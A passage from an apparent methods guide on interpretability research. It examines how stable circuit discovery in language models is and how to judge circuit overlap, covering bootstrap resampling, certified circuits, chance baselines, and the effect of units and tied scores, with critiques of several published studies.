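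If the rare-name claim holds under mean ablation at every size but fails under resampling, the common-name circuit can pick the right name when the rest of the model is uninformative, but not when it is promoting other names. That is a real finding, and the claimant should state it in those words. If the claim holds for accuracy but fails for logit difference, it is only about which name gets the higher logit, and it doesn't guarantee anything about prompts where the margin is small. A claim that holds only for large circuits should be compared with random circuits of the same size before anyone believes it. If the claim fails for only one discovery method, the claimant should check whether that method's circuit worked on the common-name sentences. If it didn't, the method failed and its result should be disregarded. If it did, there is a working circuit for common names that does not carry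 over to rare ones, which casts doubt on the claim.

Sometimes the failures follow no pattern, and one seed passes while the next fails under the same baseline and metric. The claimant can't honestly fix this by narrowing the claim, because only chance separates the passes from the failures. When a narrower claim does fit the pattern of failures, the claimant found it by looking at the results, so it still needs to be tested on new prompts.

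## Resampling the inputs and reporting a range of circuits

A sweep varies the method, usually on one fixed set of prompts. But rerunning the same pipeline on another hundred sentences from the same templates will usually give a somewhat different circuit. Suppose common-name sentences give one circuit and rare-name sentences give another. Part of that difference would have appeared between two batches of common-name sentences, and researchers can't tell how large that part is from only one circuit per group. The remedy is to find each circuit many times on resampled prompts and report the range of results.

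### How much scores and circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues began by computing the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. They did this for IOI and for Greater-Than, a task in which the model reads the year a war began and has to name a later year for its end. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

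Variation in an edge's score across prompts need not make circuits unstable, because discovery averages the scores. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. In either case, an edge that averages twice the threshold will reliably stay in the circuit, but a small error can move an edge close to the threshold in or out.

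The team then reran the whole discovery process with EAP-IG on resampled data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 when they resampled a fixed dataset by bootstrap, 0.79 when they generated fresh datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

Changing a method option sometimes produced circuits with even less in common. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting's circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit on Greater-Than, and another had an overlap of 0.071 on IOI. These overlaps are so low partly because the circuits were tiny. Based on the published sizes, 0.086 means that a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 shared three edges, and their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. The 0.071 means that a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared one edge. The IOI circuits also gave a different answer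 from the full model on about 69% of prompts, so they were not working circuits. The Greater-Than circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts, so they are better evidence that a method option can change a usable circuit.

### Running a bootstrap

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary between samples when only one sample is available. For a circuit, it goes like this:

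1. Collect $N$ prompt pairs from one input group, keeping each clean prompt with its corrupted partner.
2. Draw $N$ pairs at random with replacement. Some pairs will occur two or three times, and about 37% will not occur at all.
3. Run the entire discovery pipeline on the draw, including the threshold and the removal of disconnected edges.
4. Repeat with new draws. Méloux and colleagues made 100.
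5. Record the share of circuits that include each edge and the Jaccard index of each pair of circuits. Measure every circuit's faithfulness on prompts that played no part in finding it.

Resampling takes little compute for methods that score each prompt separately and then average, as EAP does. The researcher can store each prompt's scores and only recompute the average for each new draw. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, used this shortcut on an image classifier, where 1,000 resampled circuits took about 2.4 times as long as a single one. ACDC doesn't allow this shortcut, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

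Researchers need to decide whether to resample sentences or templates. If the rare-name sentences come from 15 templates, a draw of individual sentences will nearly always include all 15, so the bootstrap measures how the circuit varies with names and objects but not how it would vary with other templates. Drawing whole templates with replacement estimates the variation across templates, though only roughly when there are 15. That variation could be large, since Wu and colleagues found families of templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common.

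It is also easy to make the resulting intervals too narrow. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to filter edges. They kept an edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lay entirely on one side of a significance threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over $\tau$ bootstrap runs. But each of those scores is already an average over $N$ prompts, so $\sigma_e$ is itself an estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval shrink as the computer does more runs, even though the researcher has learned nothing more about the model. With 100 runs the interval is ten times too narrow as a statement about new prompts. The filter may still help to build faithful circuits, which was its purpose, but for reporting uncertainty the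 interval should be $\mu_e \pm z\sigma_e$.

### Why the bootstrap looked less stable than fresh data

Méloux and colleagues' detailed results cast doubt on their conclusion that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. They based this conclusion on averages that cover different sets of tasks, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. The table below adds the averages over the five model–task combinations that all three procedures cover, and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

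| | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index, as published | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean Jaccard index, five shared combinations | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Circuit error, Llama-3.2-1B on IOI | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Circuit error, GPT-2 small on IOI | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The gap is even wider on matched tasks. Statistical theory predicts almost no gap, because the averages from two bootstrap draws of $N$ prompts should differ by about as much as the averages from two fresh datasets of $N$ prompts. The repeated prompts in bootstrap draws therefore can't explain it. Resampling alone should not turn a circuit that matches Llama on 85% of prompts into one that matches it on 34%, so the circuit errors suggest that something else changed between the experiments, perhaps the size of the datasets. Because the comparison is probably between poor circuits and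 good ones, it gives no reason to think that bootstrapping exaggerates instability or that paraphrasing is harmless.

A researcher with a fixed collection of prompts has to rely on the bootstrap, but one with a prompt generator can check the bootstrap by drawing fresh datasets of the same size as the original and comparing the spread of results across them with the bootstrap's spread. If the two spreads differ a lot, there is probably a mistake in the setup.

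Stability is also hard to interpret without the circuit's size. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement had a Jaccard index of 1.00 under the bootstrap, but at the same settings the method returns a circuit with only one edge.

### Noise, mixed inputs and real alternatives

Circuits from repeated runs can differ because of sampling noise, which using more prompts will reduce. They can also differ because the input group mixes prompts that the model handles in different ways, or because the model contains several subgraphs that can each do the task. Using more prompts will not remove either of these causes.

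Mixed inputs are hard to detect because discovery averages over them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow treats every example as an instance of the same computation and cannot return more than one circuit. Suppose half the prompts rely on one edge and half on another, and both edges' average scores exceed the threshold. Every bootstrap run will then include both edges, so the circuit will look stable even though no single prompt uses all of it.

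A circuit is non-identifiable when several subgraphs satisfy the criteria for a circuit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The team tried every subgraph and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. These counts did not result from sampling noise, so more data would not reduce them.

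The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer. The counts probably overstate the disagreement, since adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. These are also toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the subgraphs of a language model.

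Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method trains a mask over all the edges so that the selected edges do the task with everything else set to zero, while the unselected edges fail at it. After finding one circuit, they trained another mask with a penalty on every edge that the first circuit used. On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Without the penalty, changing only the random seed produced two circuits with perfect accuracy and an index of 18.5%. On eight other tasks, the index was 5–11% with the penalty and 20–26% without it.

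Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid realisations and should not be called *the* mechanism for a task. The circuits they found exist, but several of their other results complicate this conclusion.

The number of alternatives depends on how strict the test is. The team also used Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask. When the mask only had to favour the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.064. When it had to match the model's whole output distribution, as measured by KL divergence, the figure rose to 0.34. A counting argument in the paper points the same way. If a circuit's effect on the output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions, there are so many sets of edges that some very different ones must have nearly equal sums. But each extra prompt and each extra output value is another sum that has to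 match, which leaves fewer coincidences. (The argument assumes that contributions add up linearly, which is questionable when 96% of the edges are missing.)

Circuits with low overlap can also share a few edges that account for much of their accuracy. Twenty runs with the penalty had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone scored over 90% on IOI. Three of them form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head in layer 10 to the output, and this path alone scored 86.7%. Removing its three edges from the discovered circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When the team barred the three edges from the search, it could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It did find good circuits without them after splitting IOI into sentences where the repeated name comes first and sentences where it comes second. For a same-circuit claim, whether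 a part looks indispensable can therefore depend on how the inputs are grouped.

It is also unclear whether the intact model uses both circuits. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are active in normal operation and are not backups. But removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though all but 96 of the other circuit's edges remained. An independent alternative should have kept the model working. Zero ablation may have disrupted it, or the mask may have selected a subgraph that can do the task in isolation but doesn't normally do it.

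A bootstrap alone cannot separate noise from real alternatives. It helps to repeat it with four times as many prompts, which halves the standard errors. Edges that were in doubt because of noise should then appear in closer to all or none of the resampled circuits. But a deterministic method may always pick the same one of two redundant parts, so its circuits will agree more closely as prompts are added even though an alternative exists. Finding the alternative takes a deliberate search like Chen's, or a change in some arbitrary detail of the method. For example, ACDC checks the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. Chen and colleagues varied only that order and got IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common.

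### Forms a range can take

The basic record is each edge's inclusion frequency. If $E_1, \dots, E_B$ are the edge sets from $B$ runs, then

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[e \in E_b].$$

Méloux and colleagues computed these frequencies for 330 circuits that they found in GPT-2 small while varying several method choices together. More than 98% of the model's 32,491 edges never appeared in any circuit. Of the 464 that did, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. Very few appeared in more than 80% (seven according to the caption, but four in the accompanying list). Varying the method choices therefore changed whether most of the 464 edges were included.

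A frequency depends on the runs used to compute it. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) computed frequencies over pruning thresholds on a single prompt and stressed that they describe robustness within the chosen family of settings, not the probability that an edge belongs to the true circuit. Frequencies over prompts and over methods measure different things, so researchers should report them separately.

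Edge frequencies are easier to use when the edges are sorted into three groups: core edges, which nearly all runs include; excluded edges, which nearly all runs leave out; and contested edges, which are the rest. The cut-offs are a matter of choice, but 95% and 5% are reasonable. Parekh counts an edge as core only if every run includes it, and treats any edge below 50% as noise. But an edge with a true frequency of 95% has a 36% chance of appearing in all of 20 independent runs, so requiring every run to include an edge makes the core shrink as the number of runs grows. Also, an edge with a frequency of 45% may be one of two redundant parts, and treating it as noise would discard the evidence of that redundancy.

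Agreement can also be an artefact of the settings. If each run takes a different number of edges from the top of the same ranking, every smaller circuit lies inside every larger one, and the core is just the smallest circuit. This happened on all 50 of Parekh's prompts for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, with three nested threshold settings. With nine settings chosen so that none contained another, the core matched a single setting's circuit on only eight prompts. With these nine settings, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges kept by at least one setting, and it carried about 81% of the total weight in the full graph.

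Many readers will still want a single circuit, and the simplest way to provide one is a majority vote, which keeps every edge that more than half the runs include. The resulting circuit may be one that no run found, and it may not work. Recall the invented model with a detector and two copiers, either of which can raise the right name. If 48% of runs select the detector and the first copier, 48% select the detector and the second, and 4% select all three, each copier has a frequency of 52% and the majority circuit contains both. If the 4% select neither copier instead, each has a frequency of 48%, and the majority circuit is a detector connected to nothing. Anyone who reports a core or majority circuit should therefore run it and report its faithfulness.

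The frequencies in this example also don't show that the copiers nearly always replace each other. To preserve this information, a researcher has to record each circuit and how many times it occurred, which amounts to a distribution over graphs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a set of bootstrapped circuits is a first approximation to such a distribution. One hundred runs can't cover the possible graphs of a language model, but they are enough to show which edges occur together and whether the circuits fall into clusters.

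The width of any range also depends on the unit used to describe the circuits. The two circuits that shared 4.1% of their edges shared 64% of their heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's component-level circuits overlap between unrelated tasks and also recur from one example to the next. Their neuron-level circuits differ between tasks, but they also vary between examples of the same task. A narrow range at the component level may therefore only show that the model uses the same large parts for nearly everything.

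### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues turn inclusion frequencies into a mathematical guarantee. They fix two numbers in advance, a deletion probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and a confidence threshold $\tau$ of at least 0.5, and then proceed as follows:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run any discovery algorithm on the prompts that remain, and count its circuit as one vote for or against each edge.
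3. Repeat this $n$ times, with $n = 1{,}000$ in their experiments, to estimate the probability $p_e$ that a run includes edge $e$.
4. Certify the edge as in if $p_e > \tau$ and as out if $1 - p_e > \tau$. Otherwise abstain.

The certified circuit consists of the edges that are certified in. Because the votes only estimate $p_e$, each decision must pass a statistical test, with a correction for testing all 32,491 edges at once. For $\tau = 0.95$ and a 0.1% chance of any mistake, an edge needs about 984 of the 1,000 votes.

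The guarantee covers edits to the dataset, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces one prompt. It holds for up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

edits, a number called the certified radius. The formula has a short explanation. Suppose someone edits $r$ prompts. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletion removes every prompt that the edits affected, and the algorithm then receives exactly what it would have received without them. The edits can therefore change $p_e$ by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. An edge that starts above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \geq 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

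Take $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$. Then $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.67$, which rounds down to 5. Five edits can lower an edge's inclusion probability by at most $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, from 0.95 to 0.54, so most runs would still include it. Six edits could lower it by 0.47, to 0.48, so most runs might exclude it.

This calculation also shows that the proof establishes less than the theorem states. The proof establishes that the majority vote on a certified edge stays the same after the edits, whereas the theorem states that the edge stays certified. After five edits, an edge might have an inclusion probability of 0.54, far below $\tau$, so someone who reran the procedure on the edited dataset could abstain on it. The certified circuit can therefore shrink, although no edge can switch from certified in to certified out.

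A larger radius requires more deletion, which leaves the algorithm fewer prompts. In the GPT-2 experiments, each task had 100 prompts for discovery, and $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.95 or 0.99. At 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of draws keep none ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), so the result depends partly on how the software handles an empty dataset. The large radii of 42 to 59 edits come from this setting. They apply to edges that discovery selects from almost any single prompt, which is a narrower definition of a circuit than the edges with the highest average score over 100 prompts.

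Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits on IOI, a harder version of IOI, and Greater-Than. They tested both kinds of circuit on ordinary prompts and on "shifted" prompts with distracting material added. The table gives each method's best accuracy and the share of the model's edges used to reach that accuracy.

| Task and test prompts | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Edges, EAP-IG | Edges, certified |
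|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| IOI, shifted | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| IOI-Hard, shifted | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Greater-Than, shifted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

On ordinary prompts, certification removed 38–75% of the edges without lowering accuracy, which suggests that many of the edges EAP-IG selects are not needed to get the right answer. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because Anani and colleagues reported the best of nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ for each row. On shifted IOI-Hard prompts, they count the certified circuit's 91% accuracy as an improvement, but the full model reaches only 79%, so the circuit answers some prompts correctly that the model gets wrong. For a same-circuit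 claim, this is a failure of faithfulness, though it is useful to someone who wants a better model.

The certificate covers only changes to the dataset. An edge certified under one ablation baseline, metric or discovery method may drop out under another. If a model has two redundant copiers and the algorithm always picks the same one, that copier will be certified as part of the circuit and the other as outside it, even if the intact model uses both. A certificate for common names also does not extend to rare names, because replacing all 100 common-name prompts with rare-name prompts takes 100 edits, which is beyond every radius in the experiments. The researcher can certify a circuit for each group separately, but then has to compare the two.

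### Reporting overlap as an interval

When each group has a range of circuits, the overlap between groups is a range too. In an invented example, a researcher runs 100 bootstraps on common-name sentences and 100 on rare-name sentences, keeping the six highest-scoring edges from each run. Ten edges appear in at least one run. Each group's core contains the edges that appear in at least 95% of its runs, and its excluded part contains those that appear in at most 5%.

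| Edge | Common names | Rare names | Status (common / rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | core / core |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | core / core |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | core / core |
| 4 | 98% | 55% | core / contested |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | core / excluded |
| 6 | 50% | 99% | contested / core |
| 7 | 30% | 25% | contested / contested |
| 8 | 24% | 1% | contested / excluded |
| 9 | 1% | 96% | excluded / core |
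| 10 | 3% | 26% | excluded / contested |

To find the lowest and highest possible overlap, treat core edges as present and excluded edges as absent, and let the contested edges fall either way. Let $a$ be the number of edges that are core in both groups and $b$ the number that might be in both but are not certain to be (edges 4, 6 and 7). Let $c$ be the number that are core in one group and excluded in the other (edges 5 and 9), and $d$ the number that are contested in one and excluded in the other (edges 8 and 10). The overlap is lowest when every uncertain edge appears in exactly one circuit, and highest when the $b$ edges appear in both and the $d$ edges in neither:

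$$J_{\min} = \frac{a}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{3}{10} = 0.30, \qquad J_{\max} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+c} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75.$$

The true limits are a little tighter because each circuit has exactly six edges. Each group has five core edges, which leaves room for one contested edge per circuit. The least similar pair of circuits shares three edges (1, 2 and 3) out of nine, or 0.33. The most similar pair also shares edges 4 and 6, for five out of seven, or 0.71.

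If the researcher had claimed in advance that the circuits overlap by at least 0.8, the claim would fail no matter which contested edges belong to the circuits. A claim of at least 0.3 would hold. A claim of at least 0.5 would remain undecided, and a researcher who had run discovery only once per group could have reported either result in good faith.

The limits are extremes, so the report should also give the typical overlap. A common-name circuit and a rare-name circuit drawn at random from these runs share 4.1 of their six edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.51. Two circuits from the same group share 5.2 edges on average, for an index of about 0.78. Resampling noise does not explain the gap between these two indices. Most of the gap comes from edges 5 and 9, which nearly every run includes for one group and leaves out for the other. More prompts may settle whether edges 4,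 6 and 7 belong in each circuit, but they are unlikely to remove the difference in edges 5 and 9, so those are the edges to investigate first. They may carry out different computations or be two routes for the same signal.

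## Judging whether two circuits overlap more than they would anyway

In the invented example, circuits for common and rare names had an average Jaccard index of about 0.51. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because circuits for two unrelated tasks in the same model might also overlap by 0.5, and so might random circuits with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. A researcher needs to know roughly what the same method would give if the same-circuit claim were false, and what it would give if the claim were true.

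### What chance predicts

Chance overlap is the Jaccard index expected between randomly drawn circuits of the same sizes. Suppose two circuits each contain $k$ edges, drawn at random from a graph of $E$ edges. Each edge in one circuit has a probability of $k/E$ of being in the other, so the circuits share $k^2/E$ edges on average and together cover about $2k - k^2/E$. Dividing gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/E}{2k-k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E-k}.$$

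GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges share 1.2 edges on average, and their Jaccard index is about $200/(64{,}982-200) \approx 0.003$. The index expected by chance rises with circuit size, to 0.18 for circuits of 10,000 edges and to one third for circuits that each contain half the graph. For circuits of different sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$, it is about $k_1k_2/(E(k_1+k_2)-k_1k_2)$, where $E$ is the number of edges in the full graph.

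The usual significance test measures how often random circuits would share at least as many edges as the real ones do. This test is very easy to pass. Two circuits of 200 edges each that share only five have a Jaccard index of 0.013, yet random circuits would share five or more edges less than 1% of the time.

Circuits for unrelated tasks also pass this test. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks, ranging from subject–verb agreement to naming capital cities, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median edge overlap between two tasks was only 0.11, but nearly every pair overlapped significantly more than uniformly random circuits would. Showing only that the circuits for common and rare names overlap more than random circuits would therefore doesn't show that they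 are any more alike than the circuits for agreement and capital cities.

Uniform chance is a weak standard because real circuits are not scattered evenly over the graph. They have to connect the input to the output, and discovery methods favour some parts of the graph regardless of the task. In the models Hanna and colleagues studied, every circuit included every MLP block, and nearly all the edges common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. They call this shared part an "MLP backbone" and consider it the main source of overlap. But excluding it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of tasks must also share a good deal outside the backbone.

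### Comparisons that are harder to beat

Repeat extractions from the same input group show how high the overlap can realistically be. If pairs of bootstrap circuits for common names have an average index of 0.78, a researcher should not expect more than about 0.78 between common and rare names, even if the model processes both kinds of name the same way.

Circuits for unrelated tasks show how much overlap the model and the method produce regardless of the task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to sets of neurons, testing whether the top 0.1% of neurons for each task overlap more between tasks from one domain than between tasks from different domains. It compares the observed difference with the differences obtained by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times. For a same-circuit claim, the comparison task should resemble the original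 in everything but the computation. A researcher studying IOI might keep the sentences about two people but stop them where the next word is a pronoun or a place.

Researchers can also make random circuits more realistic by drawing the same number of heads, MLP blocks or neurons from the same layers as the real circuit. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies this kind of test to the heads involved in sycophancy (here, agreeing with a false statement) and those involved in lying. It takes the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task, so two sets chosen uniformly at random would share about one head on average. It also compares the overlap with that produced by shuffling heads only within their own layer, because both tasks may rely on heads in the same few layers. That would raise the overlap above uniform chance even if the tasks' heads within those layers were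 unrelated.

### An early figure of 78%

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) prompted much of the interest in circuit overlap. It compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. The tasks were IOI and Colored Objects, in which the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and then ask for the colour of the pencil. The team traced both circuits by hand and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The circuits shared 25 heads, while four heads belonged only to the IOI circuit and three only to the Colored Objects circuit. The Jaccard index was therefore 25/32, or 78%, compared with about 4% expected if heads were chosen uniformly at random.

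Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for two contrasting tasks, Greater-Than and naming capital cities. They report that 17–25% of the components in those circuits also appear in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits. These percentages are not comparable with the 78%, because they are shares of one circuit instead of the union and they include MLP blocks, which the main comparison left out. For the heads alone, the Jaccard index calculated from the published lists is about 0.12 between Colored Objects and Greater-Than and 0.13 between Colored Objects and capital cities, both far below the 78%.

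The team cautions in an appendix that putting an exact figure on the similarity of two circuits is a complex problem that they do not fully solve, partly because the criteria for including a component are not well defined. They also compared the ten most important heads for each task in larger models. The two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, even though several of the IOI heads in each model did the same kind of copying on both tasks.

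The best evidence in "Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" that the two tasks share a mechanism comes from an intervention. Four attention heads that help GPT-2 Medium with indirect object identification (IOI) do little on Colored Objects. Making these heads act as they do in IOI raised accuracy on Colored Objects from 49.6% to 93.7% and changed the later copying heads as expected from the IOI circuit.

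Later work supports the link between these tasks but changes how to interpret the 78% overlap. Hanna and colleagues found an average edge overlap of 0.27 among IOI, Colored Objects and a third task that involves tracking objects in boxes. That is well above their median of 0.11 but far below 78%, probably in part because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently. Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind do not check whether two tasks share parts because they use the same algorithm or because every task needs those parts. This objection applies less to Merullo's team, since their contrasting tasks shared few heads with the main ones, but it is more serious for circuits that include MLP blocks.

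### How the unit changes the answer

Li and Subramani measured both how consistently circuits recur within a task and how specific they are to it. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and challenging parts of a set of science exam questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had at most 4 billion parameters. For each task and model, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs, keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores in their main analysis. The task circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of those per-input circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for input $i$, then

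$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

For example, Reuse@50% is the average share of an input's circuit made up of units found in at least half of the inputs' circuits.

To measure specificity, they ablated each task circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

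$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage to $A$ as ablating $A$'s own circuit. The table gives the results for EAP-IG and for relevance patching (RelP), a similar method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

| Unit and method | Median Reuse@50% | Mean specificity gap, points of accuracy |
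|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components recur across inputs but are hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits are task-specific but few of their neurons recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

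The component circuits overlap so much across tasks that they are not very task-specific. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. Neuron circuits, by contrast, overlapped more between methods on one task (0.16) than between tasks (an average of at most 0.12 in any model). Researchers who compare two input groups should therefore use the same method for both, and they should not take an index of 0.5 between component circuits as a sign of a shared mechanism.

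The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, one of the five models, shows how much the type of component matters. It has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. A typical EAP-IG circuit for one task contains 22 or 23 components, and 98.5% of the components in these circuits are MLP blocks. If circuits of this size were drawn uniformly at random from all components, their average overlap index would be about 0.05. But any two sets of 22 MLP blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, and random sets of that size have an average index of about 0.73. The published counts give an average index of about 0.81 between tasks, which is 16 times the uniform baseline but only slightly above the average for random circuits with the same number of MLP blocks.

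MLP blocks can't be matched by both layer and type. Each layer has only one, so a random circuit matched this way would contain the same MLP blocks as the real circuit. Matching by both works only for heads and neurons, because each layer has several of them.

The shortage of MLP blocks also weakens another of Li and Subramani's results. They compared ablating each task circuit with ablating random components outside it, matched in number and type, and concluded that the model relies on most of the circuits. If 22 of the 26 MLP blocks are in the circuit, only four remain outside it, so the match cannot have been exact. The specificity gap does not depend on this control.

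### Do features solve the problem?

Li and Subramani tested whether features, which are supposed to correspond to something the model represents, are a better unit than components or neurons. They used published sparse autoencoders, the networks that learn to pick out features, for Gemma-2-2B. Average Reuse@50% was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition alone. Component circuits reached at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap, measured this time as a percentage of baseline accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect, but the trade-off was much the same for both. The test covered only one model, though autoencoders with four times as many features did no better on the three tasks where the team tried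 them.

Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features of each individual prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Two groups of prompts written from the same templates could therefore overlap in a large, stable set of features that has nothing to do with choosing between the names.

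It helps to look at what the shared parts do. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which sent about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Overlap in parts like these could be used to support a claim about almost any task. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the parts shared across word frequencies in their copying task included an unusually high proportion of heads that attend to the previous token, a known step in copying. This is better evidence for a shared copying mechanism than the size of the overlap.

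High overlap between whole components is weak evidence that two circuits are the same, and low overlap would be surprising. High overlap is good evidence when the circuits are made of neurons, but low overlap may only reflect how much circuits vary within each group. Reporting heads and MLP blocks separately takes little extra work and keeps shared MLP blocks from hiding a difference in heads. Researchers with the resources should also report overlap for a finer unit.

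Li and Subramani's component circuits overlapped heavily, but Hanna and colleagues found low overlap between most pairs of tasks. Their circuits were also made of heads and MLP blocks, and each covered about a quarter of the model on average. They used mostly different tasks from Li and Subramani, and set circuit size by faithfulness instead of taking a fixed percentage. The expected overlap between unrelated tasks thus varies between studies, so a researcher has to measure it with the same pipeline used for the claim.

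### Tied scores

Some overlap comes from the way software sorts a list. Sheng and Fu (2026) found this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, while comparing two models rather than two groups of inputs. Both were 8-layer transformers trained to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One had ordinary dense weights, and the other was trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model, Sheng and Fu counted the circuit connections through each of its 1,024 heads and kept the ten heads with the highest counts. On proofs that both models got right, the two sets of heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.666.

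But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads instead, leaving the circuits and counts unchanged, the index fell to 0.028, so nearly all the apparent agreement had come from the numbering.

Suppose the same 40 heads tie for all ten places in both circuits. Filling the places in numerical order gives two identical lists and an index of 1, while choosing heads at random, separately for each circuit, gives an index of about $10/(80-10) = 0.14$.

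A significance test did not catch the problem. Sheng and Fu compared the 0.666 with random sets drawn from the 31 heads that appeared in at least one of the lists, and obtained $p < 0.001$. The test asks whether lists like these would arise by uniform sampling, and a fixed numbering is not uniform sampling. A separate analysis with a scoring method that produced no ties gave an index of 0.00585, against a chance level of 0.00534. (This doesn't prove that the models use different algorithms, because heads with the same number in separately trained models need not do the same job.)

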